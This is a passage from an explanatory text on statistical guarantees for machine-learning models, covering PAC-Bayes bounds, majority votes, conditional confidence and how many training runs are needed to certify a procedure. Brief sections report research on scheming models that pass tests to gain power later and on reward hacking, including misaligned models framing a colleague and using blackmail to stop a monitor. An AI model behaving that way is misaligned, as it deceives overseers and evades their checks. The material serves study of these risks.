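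This term therefore depends on the draw. Viallard and colleagues used neural networks in which P and Q are normal distributions with the same variance σ² for every weight, centred on two sets of trained weights, v and w. The divergence is then the squared distance between v and w divided by 2σ². For one model drawn from Q, the logarithm has a mean equal to the divergence and a standard deviation of √(2 KL). If the divergence is 5,000, the logarithm will usually be between 4,800 and 5,200. If the drawn model also has a training error of 2%, its limit will usually be between 14.7% and 15.5%, so moving from the average to a single model barely changes the limit here.

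However, the bound no longer covers every Q at once, so the developer must fix in advance the algorithm that turns data into Q. The developer can still draw ten models and keep the best if δ is divided by ten, which adds only 2.3 to the 5,009 in the numerator.

The single-draw term can also be hard to minimise during training, because it changes with each draw. Viallard and colleagues replaced it with the Rényi divergence, another measure of the distance between Q and P, which is the same for every draw. Its extra confidence term is only about 0.002 on the right-hand side with 5,000 examples, but the divergence itself can be much larger. For the normal distributions above, the version they used is exactly twice the KL divergence, which raises the limit in the worked example from 15.1% to 24.1%.

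Even so, the Rényi version worked better when they trained networks to minimise the bounds. In one setting, where test error was around 10%, the three older single-draw bounds were between 83% and 99%, and the Rényi bound was about 11%. Bastian and colleagues found the opposite in 2026 for votes among simple classifiers, where the older form consistently gave tighter bounds. This is probably because a vote has far fewer parameters than a network, so the single-draw term hinders training less.

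### A fresh model for every input

A developer can also make the PAC-Bayes average apply to the deployed system by having the system draw a new model from Q for every input. Its chance of failing on a new input is then R(Q), so the 15.1% limit applies to the system's failure rate. Researchers call such a system a Gibbs classifier, or a stochastic neural network if the models are neural networks.

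If one model in 100 under Q always fails and the others never do, drawing a new model for every input gives each user a 1% chance of failure on each use. This resembles scattered failures more than the earlier case of one bad run, because no user has to keep using the bad model.

Hardly anyone deploys a system this way. Bastian and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient needs one reproducible answer, but a system that redraws its model could give different answers for the same scan. Redrawing a large network also takes a lot of computation. With a billion weights and a normal distribution for Q, the server would have to generate a billion random numbers for each request, and could no longer process many requests together with the same weights.

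The PAC-Bayes guarantee averages over random draws of the weights, so a language model with fixed weights is not covered just because it samples its tokens at random.

### Majority votes and the factor of two

Another way to get a fixed system out of Q is to let all its models vote. The majority vote returns the answer with the most weight under Q, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. Its failure rate is at most twice the average:

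R(majority vote) ≤ 2 × R(Q).

When the vote is wrong on an input, the correct answer has at most half the weight, because otherwise it would have won. Models that fail on that input therefore have at least half the weight, so the input adds at least half as much to the average failure rate as to the vote's failure rate.

In the worked example, the limit on the vote's failure rate is 30.2%. A vote can do worse than its average member. Suppose slightly more than half the models fail on the same 30% of inputs and no model fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then a little over 15%, but the vote fails on 30% of inputs.

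Usually a vote does better than its members, because their mistakes fall on different inputs. The factor-two bound takes no account of this. The second-order bound does, by using the joint error, which is the probability that two models drawn independently from Q both fail on the same input. The vote's failure rate is at most four times the joint error. The C-bound also uses how often two models disagree. Here is what each formula gives for the earlier arrangements of 100 failures among 100 runs and 100 inputs, if all 100 models vote with equal weight:

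| Arrangement | Average failure rate | Vote's failure rate | Factor-two bound | Second-order bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered failures | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| One bad run | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Shared failures | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 3.96% |

The two more detailed bounds are much tighter than the factor-two bound when the models fail on different inputs, but looser when every model fails on the same input. These figures assume that the joint error and the disagreement are known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from data, which loosens the bounds.

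Bastian and colleagues avoided these formulas by putting the random draw in a different place. Their Q is a distribution over sets of voting weights, and one draw from it fixes a complete majority vote. A single-draw bound then applies directly to that vote. They compared this with the factor-two bound and with a 2021 method that draws a new set of voting weights for each input. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with decision trees as voters, the averages over ten repeats were:

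| Method | Limit on failure rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-two bound | 47.2% | 22.4% |
| New vote for each input | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| One vote, single-draw bound | 16.0% | 14.8% |

Fixing the vote raised the limit by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers split the training data in two, trained a set of trees on each half, and tested each set's vote on the other half. The 16.0% limit applies only to the average failure rate of the two votes, so one of them could have a failure rate of up to 32%.

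The tests with two classes did not need this split, and the limit there covers a single vote. Fixing the vote raised the limit more on small data sets. For survival after surgery, with 306 patients, the limit rose from 42.2% to 51.5%.

A classifier with a lower limit on its error can still make more mistakes. On a data set about incomes, the single-draw method had a limit of 26.8% and a test error of 24.1%, while votes trained with the second-order bound had a limit of 53.3% and a test error of 17.0%. Training the single-draw method to minimise its bound led to a model that was easier to certify but less accurate.

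### How Q differs from the spread between seeds

Varying the seed in ordinary training also produces a distribution over models, but nobody knows how to write down its density for a neural network, so nobody can compute its divergence from a prior. If Q instead puts all its probability on one trained checkpoint and the prior is a normal distribution, the divergence is infinite, because the prior gives any exact set of weights a probability of zero.

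Researchers therefore usually choose a Q that they can compute. Viallard and colleagues took the weights from one training run and added normal noise, with variances from 0.000001 to 0.001. The bound is valid whatever seed produced those weights, provided the developer chose the seed without looking at the data. But it describes only models close to one checkpoint, and the noise level determines how close. Another seed could lead to distant weights with different behaviour, which the average over Q does not include. A single-draw bound likewise applies to the checkpoint with noise added, so the developer has to deploy that noisy version for the guarantee to hold.

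All these bounds also assume no distribution shift. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that people who live at high altitude have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level. Neither a smaller δ nor more training data from sea level would make a bound apply to people at high altitude.

### How tight the bounds are for real networks

For small image classifiers, researchers have obtained useful bounds by learning the prior from part of the data. Viallard and colleagues trained a network on one part, saved its weights after each pass through the data, and treated each saved version as the centre of a possible prior. They then used the rest of the data to choose among these priors, continue training and compute the bound. Choosing among T priors adds only ln T to the numerator. Since training starts from a good model, the weights don't have to move far and the divergence can stay small. If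 they don't move at all, the divergence is zero and the result is essentially a bound from held-out data.

Recent work on neural networks still relies on small benchmarks. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) developed tighter bounds and better ways to minimise them during training. They tested these on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

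Useful bounds are much harder to obtain for large language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that bounds on their weights are often vacuous, mainly because there are so many weights for the amount of data. It applies PAC-Bayes to the choice of a prompt instead, while *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* applies it to combining already trained models. Both use the new data to select something much smaller than a full set of weights, which helps to keep the divergence low. The guarantee then covers that selection and does not explain why the original training worked.

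*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) does give limits for two complete language models. It measures loss in bits per token, where a lower number means better predictions, and compares each limit with the loss from guessing uniformly among all the tokens in the vocabulary:

| Model | Uniform guessing | Limit with 200,000 calibration samples | Limit with 32,000 |
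|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 bits | 14.84 bits | 20.11 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 bits | 13.60 bits | 15.42 bits |

Three of the four limits are better than guessing, but too weak to be useful in practice. For GPT-2 Small, a loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. For Gemma-2B, the better limit is equivalent to guessing among about 12,000 of roughly 256,000 tokens. Both models are also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and GPT-2 Small dates from 2019.

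## What a probability over training runs says about the run that happened

Before training, a single-draw bound with δ = 5% means that the developer has at most a 5% chance of getting a model that breaks the bound. Once training is over, the model either meets the bound or does not, and no further chance event will settle the matter. The developer still has to decide whether to deploy it, and may want to go on using the 5%. The argument for doing so is short:

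1. The model is one draw from the training procedure.
2. Nothing known about the model marks it out from the other draws.
3. Confidence that the model is good should therefore equal the share of draws that are good.

### Selected runs

Developers rarely deploy whatever the first run returns. Suppose 5% of runs produce a bad model, and a developer trains ten models and deploys the one with the best held-out score. If the scores are unrelated to which models are bad, the chance of deploying a bad one stays at 5%. If bad models always score worst, the developer deploys one only when all ten are bad, and the chance of that is about one in ten trillion. If bad models always score best, perhaps because they exploit a quirk of the held-out data, the chance rises to 40%, the probability that at least one of the ten is bad.

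The argument can account for the selection of a model by treating it as part of the procedure. The relevant figure is then the share of complete rounds of training and selection that end with a bad model, and records of single runs do not measure this share.

A developer who trains only once still has to specify which other runs count when giving a probability that the model is bad. The model belongs to the group of runs on the same data with different seeds, the group of runs on fresh data, and the group of all models the company has trained in a similar way. The share of bad models may differ between these groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A generalisation bound avoids it by specifying which randomness its failure probability δ is taken over.

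Some developers always set the seed to 42, so the seed is not drawn at random. The argument can still hold if nobody has reason to think 42 is better or worse than other seeds, but it then relies on what people know about the run rather than on how the run was produced.

### Recognisable subsets

Sometimes you can tell from the data that a run was unlucky. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) gives a small example. A statistician makes two independent observations, each equally likely to be θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, where θ is an unknown whole number. The statistician then reports the interval from the smaller to the larger, which contains θ in seven cases out of nine, or 78%.

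The interval always contains θ when the two observations differ. For example, if they are 3 and 5, θ must be 4. If both are 3, the interval is only the number 3, which equals θ one time in three. Someone who has seen the data should not be 78% confident in either case.

Casella, in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, traces this concern to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher thought a probability applied to the case at hand only if nobody could recognise a subset of cases that included it and had a different probability. Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned the idea into a test based on bets.

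Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, use a version of Buehler's test in which an inspector sees the data and the interval, but not the true value, and can object to the interval. For a 95% interval, she wins $1 if she objects and the interval misses the true value, and loses about 5 cents if it contains it, so objecting at random would break even on average. If she has a strategy that makes money on average whatever the true value is, the intervals she objects to form a recognisable subset with coverage below 95%.

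One example comes from David Cox. Suppose an instrument has a standard deviation of 1 for half of its measurements and 5 for the other half, and the user can see which applies. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the measurement. Another method uses 2.58 standard deviations for the precise measurements and 1.70 for the imprecise ones. It also has 95% coverage overall and its intervals are shorter on average, so it looks better to anyone who compares only averages. But it covers the true value for 99% of precise measurements and only 91% of imprecise ones. The inspector objects to every imprecise measurement and gains about 4 cents each time, on average.

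Spanos (2012) objects that the model in a well-known example, similar to the one with whole numbers, is irregular because the values the data can take depend on the unknown parameter. Cox's example does not have this feature, since its errors follow ordinary bell curves. Even Student's t interval, the standard interval for a mean, has recognisable subsets. Brown (1977), in *Conditional Confidence Statements and Confidence Estimators*, works through the 90% interval for two observations. Coverage is at least 93.3% when the sample mean is within one sample standard deviation of zero, but can be as low as 80% otherwise.

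A developer who uses split conformal prediction can be in the same position. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are over 70. A model's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20 for these patients and between 0 and 10 for younger ones. A threshold of 10 gives 90% coverage. If only 12 of the 100 calibration patients are over 70, the threshold will typically be about 9.6, which covers only 86% of patients. The guarantee over all calibration sets is still correct, but the developer can see from the patients' ages that this set was unlucky.

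### Conditional confidence

In *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, Kiefer proposed that the stated confidence should vary with how clear-cut the outcome is, while keeping a frequency interpretation. The statistician sorts the possible data sets into groups and works out how often the method is right within each group. After seeing the data, she reports the figure for the group that contains them.

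A developer's records might show that the training error jumps suddenly in a fifth of runs. Of the runs with a jump, 21% produce a bad model, compared with 1% of the smooth runs, so 5% of all runs produce a bad model. After a smooth run, the developer can report a 1% chance of a bad model.

Brown stresses that the statistician must choose the groups in advance and be prepared to report the figure for any of them. In this example, a developer who would report 1% after a smooth run must also be willing to report 21% after a jump. A developer who reports 1% after smooth runs but the overall 5% after jumps will report risks that average 1.8%, when the true average is 5%.

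Conditioning can also weaken the guarantees a statistician can give. In Brown's example with two observations, the guaranteed coverage is 93.3% in one group and 80% in the other. These guarantees average between 80% and 86.7%, depending on the true mean and spread, compared with 90% for the single unconditional guarantee. The average is lower because each group's guarantee must hold for the least favourable values of the unknown quantities. Bickel accepts that recognisable subsets are everywhere and treats the unconditional figure as a practical approximation for when a more careful analysis would take too many resources.

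Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no recognisable subset remains to condition on if the confidence is based on the full likelihood, which is the probability of all the data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. Their proof relies on a known probability model with one unknown number. Nobody has such a model for how a neural network's weights and training history relate to its failures in use, so a developer cannot rule out that a closer look at the checkpoint would justify a different probability.

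### The frequentist reply

Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, would have rejected the third step of the argument. In his theory, the 95% describes how often the method succeeds, and a particular interval either contains the true value or does not. Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics Are There Any?*, defends this view by imagining a fair coin that someone has already flipped but kept hidden. Kiefer would still bet as though heads had a 50% chance, but he would not call this a probability, because nothing random is left to happen.

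Lee (2026) argues in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* that this rule, taken strictly, would forbid calculations that statisticians make all the time. Suppose 10% of people in an area have flu, and a test detects 75% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of people without it. A patient who tests positive has an 81% probability of having flu. She already has it or does not, but her doctor still needs the 81% to decide on treatment. Similarly, someone who has calculated 1,000 intervals needs a probability for each to estimate how many are likely to be right.

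Lee's own rule is to keep the original probability unless new information reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. He concedes that the original probability can look odd. For example, a method that returns the set of all possible numbers 95% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, has 95% coverage, even though anyone who sees the result knows whether it is right.

The dispute over the word "probability" matters little for a decision about deployment, since Kiefer would place the same bets as his opponents. Berger notes that Fisher, Neyman and Harold Jeffreys interpreted the 95% interval for a normal mean in three different ways but agreed on the interval itself. In practice, the developer needs to find out whether anything known about this model justifies a figure other than 5%.

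### The share of bad runs as a starting probability

Test results are the most common source of such information. Suppose 5% of runs yield a bad model that fails on 2% of inputs, and the other 95% yield a good model that fails on 0.01%. A developer tests one model on 200 independently drawn inputs and sees no failures.

Out of 100,000 runs, 5,000 would produce bad models and 95,000 good ones. A bad model passes all 200 tests with probability 0.98^200, or 1.76%, so about 88 would pass. A good model passes with probability 0.9999^200, or 98.0%, so about 93,119 would pass. About 0.09% of the 93,207 models that pass would be bad. The expected failure rate of the developer's model falls from 0.11% before the tests to 0.012% after it passes them.

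This is Bayes' rule with the share of bad runs as the starting probability. Kiefer objected to starting probabilities based on personal opinion, but he wrote that any statistician would use one that came from a known physical process. A measured share of bad runs would qualify, provided the model is a random draw from those runs.

The table gives the updated probability of holding a bad model for different starting shares:

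| Share of bad runs | No failures in 200 tests | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 3.6% | 88% |
| 5% | 0.09% | 16% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 55% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 79% | 99.9% |

Even a developer who started at 50% can be fairly confident in the model after a clean test, but if the model fails once, how confident the developer should be depends heavily on the starting share.

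The result also depends on how often the bad models fail. If they fail on 0.1% of inputs instead of 2%, 200 clean tests lower the probability only from 5% to 4.2%. A training-conditional guarantee sets no limit on the failure rate of the bad models.

The test must also contain the inputs on which bad models fail. Suppose a model has a 5% probability of being bad before testing, and these inputs make up 2% of inputs in use but only 0.2% of test inputs. After 200 clean tests, the probability that the model is bad is still about 3.4%. If the test contains none of these inputs, good and bad models are equally likely to pass, so the probability stays at 5% however many tests the model passes.

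### A disposition and a rate

"There is a 5% chance that training produced a model with an unwanted disposition" is a different claim from "the model misbehaves in 5% of conversations". If a model misbehaves independently in 5% of conversations, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing it happen within 59 conversations. In the first case, there is a 95% chance that the model doesn't have the disposition, and then no number of conversations will show it. If the model does have it, so does every copy, because all the copies share the same weights.

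The 5% probability that a model has the disposition also doesn't determine how often such a model would act on it. If it did so in one conversation in 10,000, the expected rate before anyone tested the model would be 5% of that, or five conversations in a million. If the model did have the disposition, a test of 200 conversations would miss it 98% of the time. If the model acted on it only in circumstances that had not yet arisen, it would show no misbehavior until they did, and then many copies might misbehave at once.

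Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* contains an early estimate of this kind, for "schemers", models that behave well during training to gain power later. Carlsmith gave about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce one, assuming they were used on goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. This was a personal judgement, as he had no collection of such training runs in which to count the schemers. Ordinary tests might do little to change the figure, since a schemer would try to pass them.

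A judgement like this can also combine two kinds of uncertainty. A 25% chance of a schemer could mean that one run in four would produce one. A developer who trained two models independently would then have a 94% chance that at least one was not a schemer. The 25% could instead reflect uncertainty about the whole procedure, which might produce a schemer every time or never. Training a second model would then add no protection, and the chance that at least one was not a schemer would still be 75%.

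## Testing a training procedure is harder than testing a model

A developer who wants to use the share of bad runs as a starting probability cannot learn that share by testing one model, however thoroughly. The developer needs more training runs, and perhaps more training data.

### Three failure rates

Suppose a developer has trained a model f on the data set D. "The failure rate" could then mean three things:

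| Quantity | Symbol | What it averages over | What a developer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk | R(f) | Inputs | New test inputs |
| Seed-averaged risk | E[R(f)] with D fixed | Inputs and seeds | More runs on the same data, and test inputs |
| Procedure risk | E[R(f)] | Inputs, seeds and training sets | New training sets, a run on each, and test inputs |

The relevant figure for Dietterich's blood-cell classifier is its model risk, and for his junk-mail filter it is the procedure risk of the learning algorithm. A laboratory that plans to retrain a model on the same collection of text needs the seed-averaged risk.

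### 299 inputs or 299 runs

A fixed model with a true failure rate of p passes all n independently drawn test inputs with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, this probability is just over 5% for 298 inputs and just under 5% for 299. So 299 inputs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails at most 1% of the time. This is the exact binomial bound for a test with no failures. With one failure, the developer needs 473 inputs to support the same claim.

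The same calculation works for training runs. If each run independently yields a good or a bad model, 299 good runs and no bad ones support the claim that at most 1% of runs are bad. Smaller numbers support much weaker claims:

| Clean results, with no failures | Highest failure rate consistent with them at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
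| 299 | 1.0% |

A developer who trains five models and finds all five good therefore cannot rule out that 45% of runs are bad.

The table also assumes that the developer can tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose a good model is one that fails on at most 1% of inputs, and the developer tests each model on 299 fresh inputs. A bad model still has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the developer needs 314 runs that all pass, and almost 94,000 test inputs in total. If all 314 runs use the same training data, the result applies only to other seeds on that data.

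Running a model on a test input usually takes much less computation than training a model. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. Each copy took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised processors. At that rate, 299 runs would take about 517,000 processor-hours, and BERT is far smaller than current models.

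### How much data a test of the procedure needs

Luo and Barber use the name EvaluateAlg for the question about procedure risk and EvaluateModel for the question about model risk. They point out that a paper may claim that "logistic regression performs well on this problem" when its only evidence is a held-out test of one fitted model.

In this setting, an analyst has N labelled examples and wants to show that a procedure, when trained on n examples, has risk below a threshold τ. The probability of wrongly certifying a procedure must be at most α for every possible procedure and data distribution. The power of a test is the probability that it certifies a procedure whose risk is below τ.

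Luo and Barber consider black-box tests. In these tests, the analyst can run the procedure any finite number of times, with any seeds, on subsets of the real data or on invented data, and can use earlier results to plan later runs. The analyst can also examine each fitted model in full, and can even find its largest loss over all inputs. The only restriction is that the analyst cannot reason from the procedure's code. Cross-validation is one example of a black-box test.

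If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, no black-box test has power above α. An analyst could get that much power by ignoring the data and certifying procedures at random with probability α.

The proof starts with any good procedure and constructs a second one that behaves identically unless its training set contains a particular "poisoned" example, in which case it returns a terrible model. This example is so rare that it will almost certainly not appear in the analyst's data or in any data set the analyst invents, but it still has a tiny probability of occurring. Because the loss can be as large as we like, that probability is enough to push the second procedure's average loss above τ. The analyst will almost always see identical results from the two procedures, so a test that often certified the good one would also often certify the bad one.

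This argument requires infinitely many possible examples. If there were only finitely many, an analyst with unlimited computing power could try every training set.

A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so the poisoned example has to be more common to do the same damage, and the analyst has some chance of seeing it. For a bounded loss and a large N, the limit is approximately

power ≤ α × [1 + (τ − r) / (M − τ)]^(N/n),

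where r is the true procedure risk and M is the highest risk that any model could have. (The exact theorem replaces τ with a slightly larger number.)

Suppose the procedure is perfect, so r = 0. Let M = 100%, τ = 10% and α = 5%. The term in square brackets is 1/0.9, so the limit reaches 100% when 0.9^(N/n) falls to 5%. This happens at N/n = 28.4. The analyst therefore needs about 28 times as much data as one training run uses. For a procedure that is good but not perfect, the test has much less power with the same data:

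| Total data, as a multiple of one training set | Maximum power if the true risk is 0% | Maximum power if the true risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 41% | 15% |
| 28 | 96% | 23% |

The factor of 28 also follows from the poisoned example. Suppose 10% of training sets contain it and produce a model that always fails, while the other 90% produce a perfect model. The procedure risk is then 10%. The chance that the analyst's N examples do not include the poisoned one is 0.9^(N/n). This chance stays above 5% until the analyst has about 28 training sets' worth of data.

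A simple test comes close to this limit when every loss is 0 or 1. The analyst splits the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains a model on n examples from each batch, and tests it on the one left over. Each batch gives an independent pass or fail, and the probability of a fail equals the procedure risk. The binomial bound then applies, so 29 passes without a fail certify a risk below 10% with 95% confidence. Luo and Barber's theorem shows that more elaborate methods can hardly do better without further assumptions, even though this one tests each model only once.

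They also give an example with a single batch, so N = n + 1. There are two equally common labels, and the analyst only wants to show that the procedure does better than guessing, so τ = 50%. The analyst trains one model and tests it on one example. A procedure that guesses would pass half the time, so the analyst can certify only a fraction 2α of passes to keep the error rate at α. Even a perfect procedure is certified with probability only 2α, or 10% if α = 5%. No other black-box test can do much better.

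If a developer trains a model on 1,000 examples, 299 more can be enough to show that the model fails at most 1% of the time. To show the same for the training procedure, the developer would need about 298,000 examples in total.

The developer could reduce the requirement by testing the procedure on smaller training sets, but the models would probably be less accurate. The result would also apply only to training sets of that size. Someone with 298,000 examples would normally want to train on most of them, but the test described here applies only to training sets of 1,000.

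Comparing two procedures is hard for the same reason. Suppose one has a failure rate 10 percentage points lower than the other, and the largest possible difference is 100 points. At α = 5%, Luo and Barber's upper limit on a test's power stays below 100% until the analyst has about 31 times as much data as one training set.

### Why stability rarely helps

Real training procedures are unlikely to collapse because of a single example, so it seems reasonable to rule this out by assuming stability. Luo and Barber measure stability by β (beta), the average change in the loss on a new input when one training example is removed. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that assuming β is at most 2/n does not improve the limit on power at all.

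The procedure with the poisoned example already satisfies this assumption, even though one run in ten produces a useless model. If n = 1,000 and 10% of training sets contain the poisoned example, the chance that any particular training example is the poisoned one is about 1 in 10,000. Removing an example therefore changes the loss by about 0.0001 on average, far less than 2/n = 0.002.

For a procedure that uses no random seed, Luo and Barber show that the average gap between a model's risk and the procedure risk is at most 2nβ. Under the much stronger assumption that β shrinks faster than 1/n, this gap approaches zero as the training sets grow, and almost every run yields a model with nearly the same risk. The analyst can then test one model and use the result for the procedure too. In the poisoned example, 2nβ is about 0.2 and the true average gap is 0.18, so testing one model gives little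 information about the procedure.

There is no useful middle ground between these cases. The strong assumption works because it makes the two questions nearly the same, but Luo and Barber note that even fairly simple procedures often vary too much to satisfy it. They also cite Kim and Barber's earlier result that it is similarly hard to establish with black-box tests that a procedure is stable.

### Retraining on the same data

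These limits apply to claims about fresh training data. A developer can still estimate how much the seed matters. In Luo and Barber's setting, the analyst chooses the seed and can repeat training as often as the budget allows. With D fixed, each new seed gives another independent draw from the models the procedure could return. If D doesn't contain the poisoned example, every run will yield a good model, and the developer will correctly conclude that the seed-averaged risk is low. But even thousands of these runs would not show what happens with a different data set.

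The developer still has to allow for the limited number of test inputs, which all the models usually share. Sellam and colleagues developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap for this. In terms of the table of runs and inputs:

1. Draw as many rows as there are runs, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw columns in the same way from the test inputs.
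3. Average the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat many times and see how much the average varies.

They used it to study gender bias in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured the correlation between a system's bias across 60 occupations and the actual share of women in each. To reduce the bias, they trained BERT on sentences with the gendered pronouns swapped. One version continued training from an existing checkpoint, and the other used the altered text from the start. They had 25 runs of each version.

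The average correlation was 0.256 for continued training and 0.192 for training from the start. Whether this difference looked convincing depended on what they resampled:

| What the researchers resampled | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Runs and occupations | 0.132 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. Resampling only the runs gives strong evidence of a difference on these 60 occupations, but the evidence is much weaker for occupations in general. Sellam and colleagues warn that leaving out either source of variation can lead to overconfident conclusions.

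The comparison between the original BERT models and those given continued training was much clearer. The correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001 even after resampling both runs and occupations. The researchers could compare each altered model with the checkpoint it came from, which removed much of the variation between seeds.

### What cross-validation estimates

When data is too scarce for a separate test set, developers often use cross-validation. As in CV+, they hold out one fold of the data at a time, often a tenth, and use it to test a model trained on the rest. They then report the average error as the error rate of a final model that they trained on all the data and never tested.

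In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) studied what a developer can learn from the cross-validation error. They proved their main results for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising the squared errors, when the true relationship is linear and the noise is normally distributed. In this setting, if the training inputs are fixed, the cross-validation error is statistically independent of the final model's true error.

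In least squares, it is a standard fact that the fitted weights are independent of the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and fitted answers. The final model's true error depends only on the weights. Adding any linear function of the inputs to the answers shifts every model's forecasts by the same amount and leaves the errors unchanged, so the cross-validation error depends only on the residuals. The two errors are therefore independent.

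Suppose two laboratories use the same inputs but measure the answers separately. Each could estimate its model's error just as well from the other's cross-validation error as from its own.

Bates and colleagues also show that, when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, cross-validation estimates the procedure risk more accurately than it estimates the final model's risk. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grows, the difference soon becomes too small to matter. The same results apply when a developer tests a model on held-out data and then retrains on all the data before deployment. If the developer instead deploys the tested model, the held-out error estimates that model's risk directly.

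Luo and Barber's limit also applies to estimates of the procedure risk. In the example where 10% of training sets contain a poisoned example, ten-fold cross-validation would give roughly the right risk on average, but it would report no errors about 90% of the time. In most other cases it would report an error rate of about 90%, since nine of the ten models would have trained on the poisoned example.

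The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation can be too narrow, even with ordinary methods. They are calculated as if the errors on different examples were independent, but each example is used to test one model and train the others. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it at the intended rate.

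They corrected this with nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation within subsets of the data to estimate how far the reported error tends to be from the true error. This gives a developer a valid interval for the final model's risk, but in the linear case it will be wider than an interval for the procedure's risk.

### Counting runs instead of test items

Many experiments aim to show that one training method is better than another. In these experiments, each training run counts as one observation of the method, no matter how many questions the researchers ask the resulting model.

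Suppose a method produces models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. A researcher trains four models and asks each one 1,000 different questions, and the models answer about half correctly. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the average score. The true standard error is about 2.6 points, because that calculation ignores the variation between runs and there are only four runs. Asking ten times as many questions would reduce the true standard error only to 2.5 points, while training four times as many models would halve it.

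*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a project whose researchers had been ranking training recipes by differences too small to establish from single training runs. Their benchmark of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, but the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

Dietterich raised the same problem with McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers by counting the test examples that only one of them gets wrong. The test works well for two fixed classifiers but does not measure how the results would change with another training set or seed. He therefore advised using it to compare learning algorithms only if that variation is small. He still recommended it for algorithms that take too much computation to run more than once, because the alternatives he tried were worse.

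A recent experiment shows how the two kinds of analysis differ. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the intended task. They trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems whose tests it could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated situations, for example by framing a colleague. The researchers tested whether first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable would prevent this.

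Starting training with the documents increased misalignment. The main chart averages four or five runs for each condition, with error bars based on the pooled test samples. Jose and Stastny point out that such error bars can understate the variation between runs, so they repeated the analysis with one score per run. The four runs that started with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

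They then used an exact permutation test. If the documents had no effect, any four of the nine scores would be equally likely to belong to the runs that started with the documents. There are 126 ways to choose four scores from nine, and the actual grouping gives the largest possible difference in averages. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008.

That is the smallest p-value this test can give with so few runs. More test questions could make each run's score more precise but could not lower the p-value further. With three runs in each group, there would be only 20 possible groupings, so the smallest two-sided p-value would be 0.1, which is too high to meet the usual 5% threshold.

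The result depended somewhat on the choice of tests. When Jose and Stastny left out a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, the p-value rose to 0.016. For the comparison with a third group, whose training instructions described cheating as acceptable, it rose from 0.008 to 0.024. Both p-values stayed below 0.05, so the main finding does not come from treating test samples as training runs.

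Researchers also have to decide what counts as a separate run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts one run for each initial seed. It treats checkpoints from the same run, and any further training from them, as repeated measurements of that run. The four runs with documents in Jose and Stastny's experiment appear to start from the same document-trained model. If so, they show how much the results vary when the later training on coding problems is repeated, but they provide only one observation of the training on documents.

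## How much training runs differ on familiar inputs

If a developer trains a standard image classifier many times and changes only the seed, the models are almost equally accurate on new images like those in the training set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with the same data and settings. Each run lasted 64 epochs, or passes through the training images. The models classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart.

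Nearly all of the 1.4-point gap between seeds is due to luck on one set of test images. The gap looks important because the two leading methods have been less than one point apart for most of the benchmark's history.

### Real differences and luck on the test set

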